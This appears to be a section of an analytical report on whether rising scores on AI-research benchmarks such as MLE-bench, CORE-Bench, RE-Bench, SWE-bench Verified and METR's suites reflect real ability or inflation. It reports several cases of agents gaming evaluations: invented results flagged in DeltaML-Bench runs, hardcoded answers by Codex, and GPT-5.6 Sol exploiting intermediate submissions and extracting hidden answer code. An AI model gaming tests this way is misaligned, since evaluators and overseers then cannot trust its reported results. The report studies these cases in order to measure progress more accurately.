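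The imitations start from 60 competitions in MLE-bench's medium, hard and development sets. A language model strips each competition down to its mathematical structure, moves it to another subject and adds some difficulty. Other model calls write a task description, a grader, and a script that generates the data according to a hidden rule. In one case, a contest to identify animals in photographs became a task of classifying road damage in 147 blurred pictures from vehicle cameras. Of 1,200 drafts, 912 survived the automatic checks, and Zhou and colleagues used 848 for training and 64 for validation. The reward trained the model to win medals on tasks like MLE-bench's. Out of a maximum of 1, the model could earn 0.1 for writing in the required format, 0.3 for a valid submission, and the remaining 0.6 by passing thresholds for the median, bronze, silver and gold.

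Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters and tested them on MLE-bench-lite, the 22 low-complexity competitions in MLE-bench, none of which had served as a seed. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the same models to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions to the 60 seed competitions. RL raised the medal rate over this baseline by 66.9% for the 8B model, 24.7% for the 14B model and 20.3% for the 30B model.

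These percentages look less impressive as counts. Each competition is worth 4.5 points, so the three models went from 3 medals to 5, from 4 to 5, and from 5 to 6. A model with a 3-in-22 chance of a medal in every competition would win five or more about one time in six by luck. The combined results are stronger evidence, because all three sizes improved and their total rose from 12 medals in 66 attempts to 16 after RL training.

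Zhou and colleagues trained the model with ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result in a loop. They also tested it with two scaffolds not used in training. The table shows the medals out of 22 under each of the three scaffolds, before and after RL.

| Scaffold | 14B before | 14B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (used in training) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
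| AIDE | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| AIRA | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Under ReAct, the two models' combined medal count rose from 7 to 11 out of 44. Under the unfamiliar scaffolds it rose from 15 to 21 out of 88, so roughly three quarters of the gain in medal rate carried over. This is decent evidence that the models learned something about the work and not only about the ReAct loop, although the 30B model gained nothing under AIDE.

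In the widest test, Zhou and colleagues used 62 Kaggle tasks from MLE-Dojo, a separate collection. Its HumanRank score reflects how many human competitors an agent outranks. With MLE-Dojo's own scaffold, the 30B model's score rose 32.4%, from 29.12 to 38.56, and the 14B model's rose 30%, from 9.62 to 12.55. With AIDE, the gains were 10.5% for the 30B model and 0.3% for the 14B model.

Much of this improvement came from submitting valid files more often. The share of valid submissions rose from 71.0% to 83.9% for the 30B model and from 27.4% to 40.3% for the 14B model. Assuming invalid submissions score zero, the average score among valid submissions rose from 41 to 46 for the 30B model and fell from 35 to 31 for the 14B model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already submitted valid files 91.9% of the time, so stronger models have much less to gain from learning this skill.

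The gap between the small models and a large one also differed between the two benchmarks. On MLE-bench-lite, the trained 30B model won six medals and Claude Sonnet 4.5 won seven, which alone might suggest that an open 30B model had nearly caught up. On MLE-Dojo, the small model scored 38.56 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.09. A benchmark-specific gain would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the scaffolds differ between the two tests and 22 competitions are too few to rank models reliably.

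### How little a held-out split proves

Zhou and colleagues kept their test competitions out of training, so the RL could not have taught the models the answers. However, experiments with RL on common language-model benchmarks suggest that a held-out split like this protects against very little, although researchers normally treat it as sufficient. In these experiments, researchers trained some models on each benchmark's training set and others directly on its test set. Training on the test set should have given an unbeatable advantage, but the two groups performed almost equally well.

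The models trained on the training set clearly did more than memorize its questions, since what they learned worked on questions they had never seen. But if training on the training set raises test scores nearly as much as training on the test set itself, the two sets are probably so alike that the test set mostly measures skill at questions of that kind. When the same researchers changed the type of question, its difficulty or the facts it assumed, RL-trained models struggled despite their strong benchmark scores. In the sum x = C + B + ε, holding out the test set removes memorized answers from B but leaves in everything else that training and test tasks share.

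SandMLE's design is better than an ordinary split because its training tasks have at most 200 examples, whereas the seed competitions average about 4 million, and its tests come from a different difficulty level. Skills that carry over despite these differences are probably of some general use. But every training and test task has a written description, a dataset, a fixed metric, a submission file and medal thresholds. An agent that has learned to work in this format would improve on all of them, and might be no better at helping a colleague who says the loss looks odd.

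### Separating the format from the skill

In *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, Cai and Behl (2026) asked GPT-5 for 1,000 machine-learning topics and had it turn them into about 500 working tasks with real public datasets and starter code. GPT-5 then attempted the tasks many times, and Cai and Behl fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to imitate about 34,000 transcripts of those attempts. They tested the models on MLGym, a benchmark of 13 tasks in which an agent has 50 rounds to improve on a baseline program. The overall score rose by 9% for the 4B model and 12% for the 8B model.

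The synthetic tasks covered far more subjects than MLGym's 13, but they used the same software, turn-by-turn format and submission rules, and the same kind of starter code. Cai and Behl wrote that with MLGym alone they "cannot fully disentangle format familiarity from substantive skill improvement". They expected some transfer to benchmarks that run differently, and named MLE-bench as one to try.

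In a later version of the paper, Cai and Behl added a 14B model and tests outside MLGym. Mean gains on MLGym, over three evaluation runs, were 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9% for the three model sizes. On MLAgentBench, which has its own code and graders, average normalized scores rose by 0.101, 0.171 and 0.294. The trained models also did about 5% better than baselines at choosing settings for training a small language model, a workflow quite unlike MLGym's. The synthetic tasks shared no eight-word sequence with either benchmark, and only 6 of the 555 were even moderately similar to benchmark tasks by an automatic measure of meaning. Cai and Behl concluded that familiarity with the format may still contribute to the gains but is unlikely to explain them fully.

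That conclusion seems right, though the estimates are noisy. In one variant, Cai and Behl used an open model, Qwen3-32B, instead of GPT-5 to produce the transcripts. The 8B model's average score rose by 3.0%, from 1.02 to 1.05. Its three runs scored 1.58, 0.63 and 0.85 before training, and 1.75, 0.55 and 0.85 after. The average gain is small compared with the differences between runs, and one run got worse.

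The error analysis shows that before training, the small models mostly failed by repeating the same useless edit until they ran out of turns. After training, they tried something else, and their most common failure became a badly formatted submission. The training therefore fixed a problem that GPT-5 and other leading models rarely have, much as SandMLE taught small models to submit valid files. Leading models fail by submitting working programs that don't beat the baseline. Enough practice might teach them to have better ideas, but experiments on small models can't show whether it would.

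A wider test of transfer would train and test agents on tasks from different fields. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) does this with *Replica*, a set of 242 training tasks from machine-learning papers and 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. In each task, the agent reads a paper with one results figure removed and has 60 minutes to reproduce the figure on a seventh of a graphics processor. Recalling familiar machine-learning experiments would help less on the test tasks. But the format is the same in both sets, and even a perfect result would not show whether the agent can decide which figure is worth making.

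### Higher scores from an unchanged model

Scores can also rise a lot without any change to the model. In the original MLE-bench experiments, Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o won medals in 17.0% of competitions with six attempts at each, about the same as the 16.9% that o1-preview, a newer and stronger model, achieved with one attempt. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 raised its rate from 8.7% to 11.8%.

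Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, systematically varied the scaffold. They described an agent as a search through possible solutions, with a set of operators that turn one candidate program into another, such as fixing a bug or refining a feature, and a policy that decides which candidate to work on next. Their best combination raised the medal rate on MLE-bench-lite from 39.6% to 47.7%, or about two more medals in 22 competitions. According to the summary in *ScienceFlow* (2026), elaborate policies such as Monte Carlo tree search gained little with AIDE's operators, and Toledo and colleagues identified the operators as a key bottleneck. *FML-bench* (2026) supports this in tests of six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks. A simple agent that always worked on its best program so far nearly matched the best tree search, and both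 were well ahead of the other four.

The largest scaffold effect comes from *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026). Each of its 48 tasks gives the agent a published paper with its code and dataset, and the agent succeeds if it beats the paper's reported result. Moukpe and colleagues compared Modular, a standard scaffold they adapted from METR's RE-Bench work, with their own scaffold, ARG, which explores several approaches in parallel, backtracks from failures and manages the model's context. The table gives the share of successful runs when each agent had either four runs of up to 6 hours per task or two runs of up to 12 hours.

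| Model | Modular, 6 hours | ARG, 6 hours | Modular, 12 hours | ARG, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.5% | 30.2% | 22.9% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5 | 9.4% | 33.9% | 15.6% | 49.0% |

With the Modular scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded more than twice as often as GPT-5 in the 6-hour runs, but GPT-5 was ahead with the ARG scaffold. A forecaster's ranking of the two models would therefore depend on the scaffold, and a forecaster tracking GPT-5 over time could mistake a change of scaffold for a 3.6-fold increase in ability. The gains were also concentrated in a few tasks, with the five best supplying 58.0% to 97.8% of the total gain over the published results, depending on the configuration.

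The scaffold also affected honesty. Automatic checks flagged 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's 12-hour runs under Modular for gaming the task, for example by inventing results, and none under ARG. Moukpe and colleagues didn't test which part of ARG made the difference or how often their checks miss gaming.

*MARS* (2026) also lists a large difference between scaffolds on MLE-bench, but the two results are hard to compare. Gemini 3 Pro won medals in 17.8% of attempts under AIDE in a controlled run. The figure for a scaffold called Leeroo is 40.0%, but it comes from the public leaderboard. Leeroo produced valid files in only 40.0% of cases, so every valid file won a medal, which is odd and leaves it unclear how the runs differed.

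Whether scaffold gains weaken a warning depends on where else the scaffold works. If a search procedure like ARG helps with any experiment that has a score, a developer can use it in its own research, and the score with the scaffold more accurately measures what the model can do. If the scaffold fits only one benchmark, the gain belongs in B. Moukpe and colleagues tested ARG only on their own benchmark. SandMLE compares several scaffolds, but only on Kaggle tasks.

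### Searching against a visible score

Regressional Goodhart also affects scaffolds that try many solutions. The agent cannot see the final test, so it picks the program with the best validation score, which it computes itself on data it has set aside. The winner may only have been lucky on that data. *ScienceFlow* reports that Toledo and colleagues found such a gap between validation and test scores, and that the gap can misdirect the search. Chan and colleagues had already found that the number of medals sometimes fell during GPT-4o's 100-hour runs, because AIDE replaced a good program with one it wrongly judged to be better.

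*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, that could see both their scores and the answers used to compute them. Each agent received a dataset, a scoring script and one file to edit. It repeatedly changed the file, ran the script and kept the change if the score improved. In the task, which came from a real application, the program had to identify which verses of the Quran appear in an automatic transcript of a recitation and split the transcript by verse. Each agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour.

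The score counts errors, so lower is better, and an empty program gets 2.0. Claude Code averaged 0.078 and Codex 0.007. Much of Codex's lead came from memorized answers. Its final programs contained 19 to 41 hardcoded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none.

Askarbekuly and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a separate test set. They also stopped showing the agents the correct answers, told them about the test set, and kept each run from seeing the others' files. Neither agent memorized answers this time, and Codex's large lead on the visible data disappeared. On the hidden test data, Codex's method was still better at finding and splitting verses, with an error of 0.085 against 0.121, though it failed to reject one recording that wasn't a recitation. Because four things changed between the experiments, it's unclear which one stopped the memorizing, and with three runs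 per agent on a single language task, the result may not generalize. But the agent that had inflated its score the most also had the better method, so an inflated score doesn't by itself show that the ability behind it is small.

### Contamination before and after 2024

All of these experiments compare a model before and after some change, but the model may have read the winning Kaggle solutions before the experiment began. If so, no test set that researchers put aside later is unseen. In Chan and colleagues' 2024 test, GPT-4o did equally well when the competition descriptions were disguised, but the two scores had standard errors of 1.0 and 0.6 points, so the test could have missed a difference of about two points, or a quarter of GPT-4o's medal rate. Chan and colleagues also compared all medal-winning programs with the top 50 public notebooks for each competition and found no copying. They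 warned that reuse of a winner's general strategy would be much harder to detect, and suggested that others regularly add new competitions.

Later work has mostly repeated the code comparison. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) used the same software to compare an agent's programs with 1,350 human solutions to 30 Kaggle competitions, and it flagged none of 924,750 pairs as unusually similar. That count is exactly 685 times 1,350, so the check probably compared each of 685 programs with the solutions to all 30 competitions. Most pairs would then have come from different competitions and had no reason to look alike. The result still makes outright copying unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that the agent knew which type of model had won.

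Other researchers assume that models have already seen the benchmark's tasks. According to *AutoMind* (2025), most MLE-bench tasks date from before 2023 and some from 2018 or earlier, so current models have probably seen them. Its evaluation therefore adds two tasks from recent competitions. Researchers often try to control for exposure by comparing two scaffolds that use the same model, but *AgentGA* (2026) points out that this doesn't fully solve the problem. One scaffold may draw out more of the model's prior knowledge than the other, and nobody has measured how much that affects the comparison.

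The clearest recent evidence comes from software engineering. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lo and Lo slightly changed either the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, then updated the solutions and tests to match. One model's score fell by 15.8 points. Another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, fell by 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%. It kept more than four fifths of its score, which suggests that most of its ability on these tasks was real. Some of the drop may come from the changed tasks being harder, so such a comparison needs older models as a control.

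*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports early cases in which some agents working on benchmark tasks referred to specific grading rules that their instructions never mentioned. Extra difficulty can't explain this. An agent might guess a common convention, but a specific hidden rule most likely came from its training data. MLE-bench's grading code is also public, so models can learn its rules the same way.

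## Score histories: how quickly the benchmarks filled up

Outsiders rarely learn how a company trained its latest model, but they can see when its scores rose. Scores on the benchmarks that forecasters most often cite as signs of automated AI research reached or came close to the maximum within about two years of the benchmarks' release. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), written by a co-founder of Anthropic, lists several of these rises as evidence that AI companies will soon be able to automate their own research. The figures are accurate, but better models are only one cause of the rises, and the leaderboards make it possible to separate out some of the other causes.

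### MLE-bench

When Chan and colleagues released MLE-bench in October 2024, their best agent won medals in 16.9% of competitions. The table gives the best medal rates at later dates, in percent, for runs of up to 24 hours, excluding entries whose developers said they had used leaked answers. The rows up to December 2025 come from Chan and colleagues' leaderboard, which lists the October 2024 agent at 17.1%. The next two rows come from *ScienceFlow*, and the last from *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't break down its results by difficulty.

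| Date | Agent and model | Easy (22) | Medium (38) | Hard (15) | All (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo, o3 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 43.6 |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8 | 57.9 | 40.0 | 59.6 |
| February 2026 | Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3 | 64.0 | 42.2 | 64.4 |
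| August 2026 | ScienceFlow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.3 | 74.6 | 44.4 | 70.2 |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | – | 70.7 |

Chen and colleagues also gave their agent 48 hours, and it won medals in 76.0% of competitions. The two figures each come from a single run and differ by four medals. The three runs of *ScienceFlow* won 54, 53 and 51 medals, so a single run can easily be off by one or two medals.

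The easy competitions no longer tell the best agents apart. Six of the entries that *ScienceFlow* compares each won 53 medals in 66 attempts on them (80.3%). On the hard competitions, no entry in that comparison exceeds 46.7%, or seven competitions out of 15. Nearly all of the gain between February and August 2026 came from the medium competitions. Chan and colleagues also list known defects in five of the 22 easy competitions. In three of these, the best human score is barely above the median, so a tiny difference in score decides the medal. Chan and colleagues have put off the repairs because making them would invalidate the existing leaderboard, and they plan to release them together in a second version.

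Much of the rise seems to come from scaffolds. Under AIDE, o1-preview won medals in 17.1% of competitions in 2024. In the *MARS* experiments, Gemini 3 Pro won them in 17.8% under the same scaffold, although Google released it more than a year later. With newer scaffolds, Gemini 3 Pro reached 50% to 64%. The comparison is rough because the hardware may have differed and AIDE may not suit newer models. Newer models clearly contributed too, since replacing o1-preview with GPT-5 under R&D-Agent, another scaffold on the leaderboard, raised the medal rate from 22.4% to 35.1% in half the running time.

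The agents that set the records of August and November 2026 do most of their work with light, cheap models. *ScienceFlow* tested its agent without one feature of the scaffold, a procedure for returning to a saved earlier state and trying another direction. The medal rate on the easy competitions fell from 80.3% to 66.7%, a difference of about three competitions.

The best 24-hour result on MLE-bench rose about four times as fast per month before February 2026 as it did from then until November, measured on the logistic scale behind the capability indices. This slowdown may not reflect slower AI progress, because the leaderboard includes only the results people choose to submit. For example, the strongest model Chen and colleagues list for MLE-bench is Claude Opus 4.7, although their paper includes results for the newer Claude Fable 5 on a different benchmark. The entries also differ in hardware,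 running time and number of runs, so *Praxist* (2026) does not present its own results alongside them.

Medal rates are a coarse measure even when agents are tested under the same conditions. *MLE-World* (2026) compares several versions of an agent, each with 51 attempts at 17 competitions. The basic version of AIDE won six gold medals and a version called Fusion won three, but Fusion submitted valid files more often (96.1% against 78.4%) and placed about 10 percentile points higher on average among the human competitors. No version won a medal in nine of the 17 competitions, so any progress on those did not affect the medal rate.

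### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce results from published papers using the original code. The agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the output. This is easier than PaperBench, where the agent has to write the code from scratch. According to figures Clark cites, the best agent solved 21.5% of the hardest set of tasks in September 2024, and the team behind the benchmark declared it solved at 95.5% in December 2025.

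The team's announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, explains how Opus 4.5's score more than doubled within about a week with no change to the model. The team first measured it at 42% with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model in Claude Code, and it scored 78%. The team checked the failures by hand, found grading errors in eight tasks, and dropped a ninth because its dataset was no longer online. These corrections raised the score to 95%.

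The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows how much of the longer trend comes from models alone. Under the CORE-Agent scaffold, the best score rose from 21.5% to 51.1%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.1. The remaining 44 points came with the new scaffold and the regrading. The leaderboard gives a hand-corrected score for only one run, so the first and last points of the trend were graded differently.

Some of those 44 points reflect ability that the old setup had hidden. Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% but lowered Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. One of the team's guesses is that Anthropic tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code. If that is right, the gain is real for anyone who uses the two together, presumably including Anthropic's own researchers. Grading errors had also hidden ability. They made little difference when the best agents scored around 20%, and came to light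 once an agent found correct solutions that the designers hadn't expected. Until the team fixed the errors, even a perfect agent would have scored well below 100%, and the shortfall would have looked like a limit of AI.

Solving CORE-Bench leaves much of the work of reproducing research untested. The benchmark includes only papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes, and it tests agents on only some of each paper's results. Its designers also held back a private set of other papers, to open once an agent passed 80%.

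### RE-Bench

The success rate on RE-Bench rose from 62% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 97% with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released three months later. GPT-5 had succeeded in 38% of its attempts, o3 in 19%, and GPT-4o in none. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* tabulates these rates from the run logs that METR has published.

Other developers' models made no such jump. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 35% of its attempts and GPT-5.3-Codex in 25%, both below GPT-5. Yet Clark puts GPT-5.2's time horizon at about six hours, longer than METR's figure for Opus 4.5. So performance on these seven tasks is partly separate from performance on METR's whole suite. The logs are consistent with METR's explanation that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimization, but they are equally consistent with heavier training on such tasks.

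The 97% also depends on how METR counts. To fit a time horizon, METR has to convert each RE-Bench score into a success or a failure, so an agent that barely passes counts the same as one that far exceeds the threshold. Anthropic's test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model has no such ceiling. According to Clark, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times with Opus 4 in May 2025 to 16.5 with Opus 4.5, 30 with Opus 4.6 and 52 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of four. A score like this can keep rising after a pass rate reaches 100%. But Anthropic has reported results on the same task for a year, so it has also had a year to train on similar ones.

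### METR's suite runs out of long tasks

METR's task suites have filled up too, which shows in the wide error bars on its time horizon estimates. On the first suite, the upper bound of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 was more than four times the estimate. In January 2026, METR narrowed the intervals by more than doubling the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more.

The problem returned with the next strong model. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 3.6 doublings, or roughly two years of progress at METR's long-run trend. In early 2026, this estimate could not show whether progress had sped up, since the interval was compatible with both a sharp acceleration and none.

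Claude Mythos Preview then scored at least 16 hours, the first result in the range METR considers unreliable. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. After that, the suite could give little more than a lower bound until METR added longer tasks later in the year.

### Runs that exploit the scoring

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had repeatedly broken the rules of its tasks during an evaluation. In one case, the model put an exploit in an intermediate submission to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

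METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes would raise the estimate to more than 270 hours, an increase by a factor of at least 24, or more than four doublings.

Both numbers are probably wrong. The 11.3-hour figure counts cheating as failure, so it may be too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. The higher figure counts cheating as success, and it is so far beyond the longest tasks in the suite that its exact size means little. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lower figure puts the model level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. According to The Decoder, METR thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

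METR also thinks the wording of the prompt and the task affects how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate can change between evaluations for reasons unrelated to ability. If cheating becomes more common, METR's rule will make the trend look slower than it is, while an evaluator who misses the cheating will report a jump.

MLE-bench's weak point is its data. Chan and colleagues list four competitions whose files leak the answers. In one, the task is to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed, and a field with the giver's username reveals the outcome. The highest entry on their leaderboard, an agent called Disarray that combines four models, won medals in 77.8% of competitions in February 2026, and its developers acknowledged using leaked labels. The four leaks could add at most 5.3 percentage points to its score, but Disarray led the next entry by 15, so it either found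 leaks that are not on the list or was a strong agent that also cheated.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the benchmark whose decline is most thoroughly documented. It contains 500 ordinary software engineering problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and it succeeds if hidden tests then pass. OpenAI helped create the set in 2024, with three engineers reviewing each problem, and used it to track progress for its Preparedness Framework.

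In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why the remaining problems were so hard. Engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a specific function name. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

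The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they remembered. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash recalled one fix including its line numbers. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention.

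The audit found about 82 faulty problems, so a model that solved every other problem but none of these would score 83.6%. Clark reports 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview on SWE-bench, presumably on this set. If so, the model passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty problems. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements from common programming conventions, but for many of them it more likely remembered the answers. Above about 84%, higher scores may mostly reflect more exposure to the answers.

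Clark nevertheless calls SWE-bench a reliable proxy for coding ability and points out that most people at leading AI companies now write their code entirely through AI systems. OpenAI says gains on the benchmark no longer reflect real ability. These views can be reconciled because the score became uninformative near the top while the ability it had tracked kept improving.

### How common saturation is

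Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are merely close together, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better model may still pull ahead. Their index is

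S = e^(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is close to 1 when the top five are indistinguishable. Because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, the index can't separate saturation from stagnation, as they acknowledge.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a benchmark with n tasks had only √n. When they used the full n, the benchmarks kept a similar order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. The choice also matters for MLE-bench, which is not in the study. Chen and colleagues' list gives its five best results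 within 24 hours, which range from 64.9% to 70.7%. For these, the index is 0.94 (very high) using √n and 0.56 (moderate) using all 75 tasks.

Older benchmarks were saturated only somewhat more often than newer ones. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, and the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included other properties, though, age and the number of tasks were the most consistent predictors. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because more tasks mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that age matters because developers repeatedly optimize against the same fixed target, though they say their data cannot show the cause. CORE-Bench went from 21.5% to solved in 15 months, so for AI research tasks a benchmark's age may matter less than how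 hard developers are working on that kind of task.

Keeping the test set private did not seem to slow saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between the 52 public and 8 private benchmarks in the study. With only eight private benchmarks, each one shifts the saturated share by 12.5 points, so the study could have detected only a very large advantage. Still, we would expect this result if practice on similar tasks saturates benchmarks, because a private test set doesn't prevent that practice. Benchmarks written by experts did better than crowdsourced ones of comparable age.

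### Why a fast rise has two explanations

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral, since a valid benchmark also fills up when models have mastered the task. Either mastery or narrow practice could have produced the rises in these histories. The timing of the rises can't distinguish the two, because a new model usually combines more computing power, better training methods and more practice tasks. Their speed can't either, because a benchmark with a steep slope, such as ARC-AGI, fills up after a modest gain in ability, whatever its source.

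Clark accepts that every benchmark has flaws and argues that the combined trend matters more than any single benchmark. That argument holds only where the flaws differ, and these benchmarks share several. Scaffold improvements raised scores on both MLE-bench and CORE-Bench, and leaked or memorized answers affected both MLE-bench and SWE-bench Verified. Grading errors instead held scores down, and scores jumped when someone fixed them.

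CORE-Bench scores rose 30 points under a single scaffold, so the gain must come from the models, not from better scaffolds or regrading. But developers may have trained those models on similar tasks, and only testing them on different kinds of tasks can show how much of the gain carries over.

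## Tests on new and expert-judged research tasks

In 2026, several groups gave leading models research tasks that developers were less likely to have trained them on. Some were new, some took people far longer than earlier tasks, and some needed expert graders because a program couldn't check the answers. Models generally kept improving on tasks that a program could score, but did much worse on those that experts had to judge.

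A task is checkable if a program or an answer key can score it, as with MLE-bench and RE-Bench. Judgment is the ability to make decisions that can't be scored at the time, such as which question to study or when to give up on an approach. Most research involves both checkable tasks and judgment. An engineer may spend the morning speeding up a training script, which can be checked with a timer, and the afternoon deciding whether an odd result deserves another week of work.

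### Longer tasks that a program can still score

Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks for METR's November 2026 update because the old suite was nearly saturated, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had noted early in the year. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot, so the pace did not slow when METR added the longer tasks.

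This makes it less likely that inflation explains most of the rise. A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year, compared with 1.7 on METR's long-run trend. If real ability still followed the long-run trend, benchmark-specific skill would have to roughly triple the measured horizon every year, and it would have to carry over to tasks METR had just added. Memorized answers probably couldn't do that unless METR took the tasks from public sources, but heavy practice on other program-checkable tasks could, because the trend still depends on tasks of that kind.

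The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, according to Faisal, since few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test task. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much errors in human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

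An error that grows with task length would also change the trend. If, for example, experts estimated one-hour tasks correctly and overestimated 40-hour tasks by a factor of two, with the error growing steadily in between, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a real one of about 4.3 months. That is still much shorter than seven. The real trend could also be steeper than the measured one if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with plots that show how well the fitted curve matches the tasks, especially as suites grow to include longer ones.

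METR also tested whether progress on checkable research work remains visible when people use the models. In a pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

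So the newer model's advantage carried over to people's work on this task. But this is a single task, and it closely resembles the optimization problems in RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 was already unusually strong. The pilot also compares the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

Some tasks that can be scored objectively need new ideas as well as engineering. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives agents a working research codebase and tests whether they can carry out a long, open-ended project in it. It includes only machine-learning tasks that code and objective metrics can score. An agent running on GPT-5 beat the baselines in 1 of 15 evaluations. With a sample that small, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%.

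This result doesn't show that GPT-5's other scores were inflated. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours, and research projects normally take people far longer, so METR's curve would predict that GPT-5 usually fails at them. The scaffold may also have affected the result, as it did for GPT-5 on DeltaML-Bench. ResearchGym reports that only leading models make real progress on its tasks, which rules out training small models on them to measure transfer directly.

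### AI-designed evaluations scored by METR's staff

Kinniment and colleagues also included a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed an AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The accounts of the evaluation-design task seem to conflict. Newsroom America and Faisal both report that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both also report that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". According to the summary at the top of Faisal's article, however, no model cleared the bar. Both reports draw on the same MIT Technology Review coverage, so they are not independent evidence.

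The most likely explanation is that a design could meet the bar by being sound enough to pass as competent work, even if it added nothing to the evaluations METR already has. If so, the best model improved a good deal within a year but still produced nothing that METR wanted to use.

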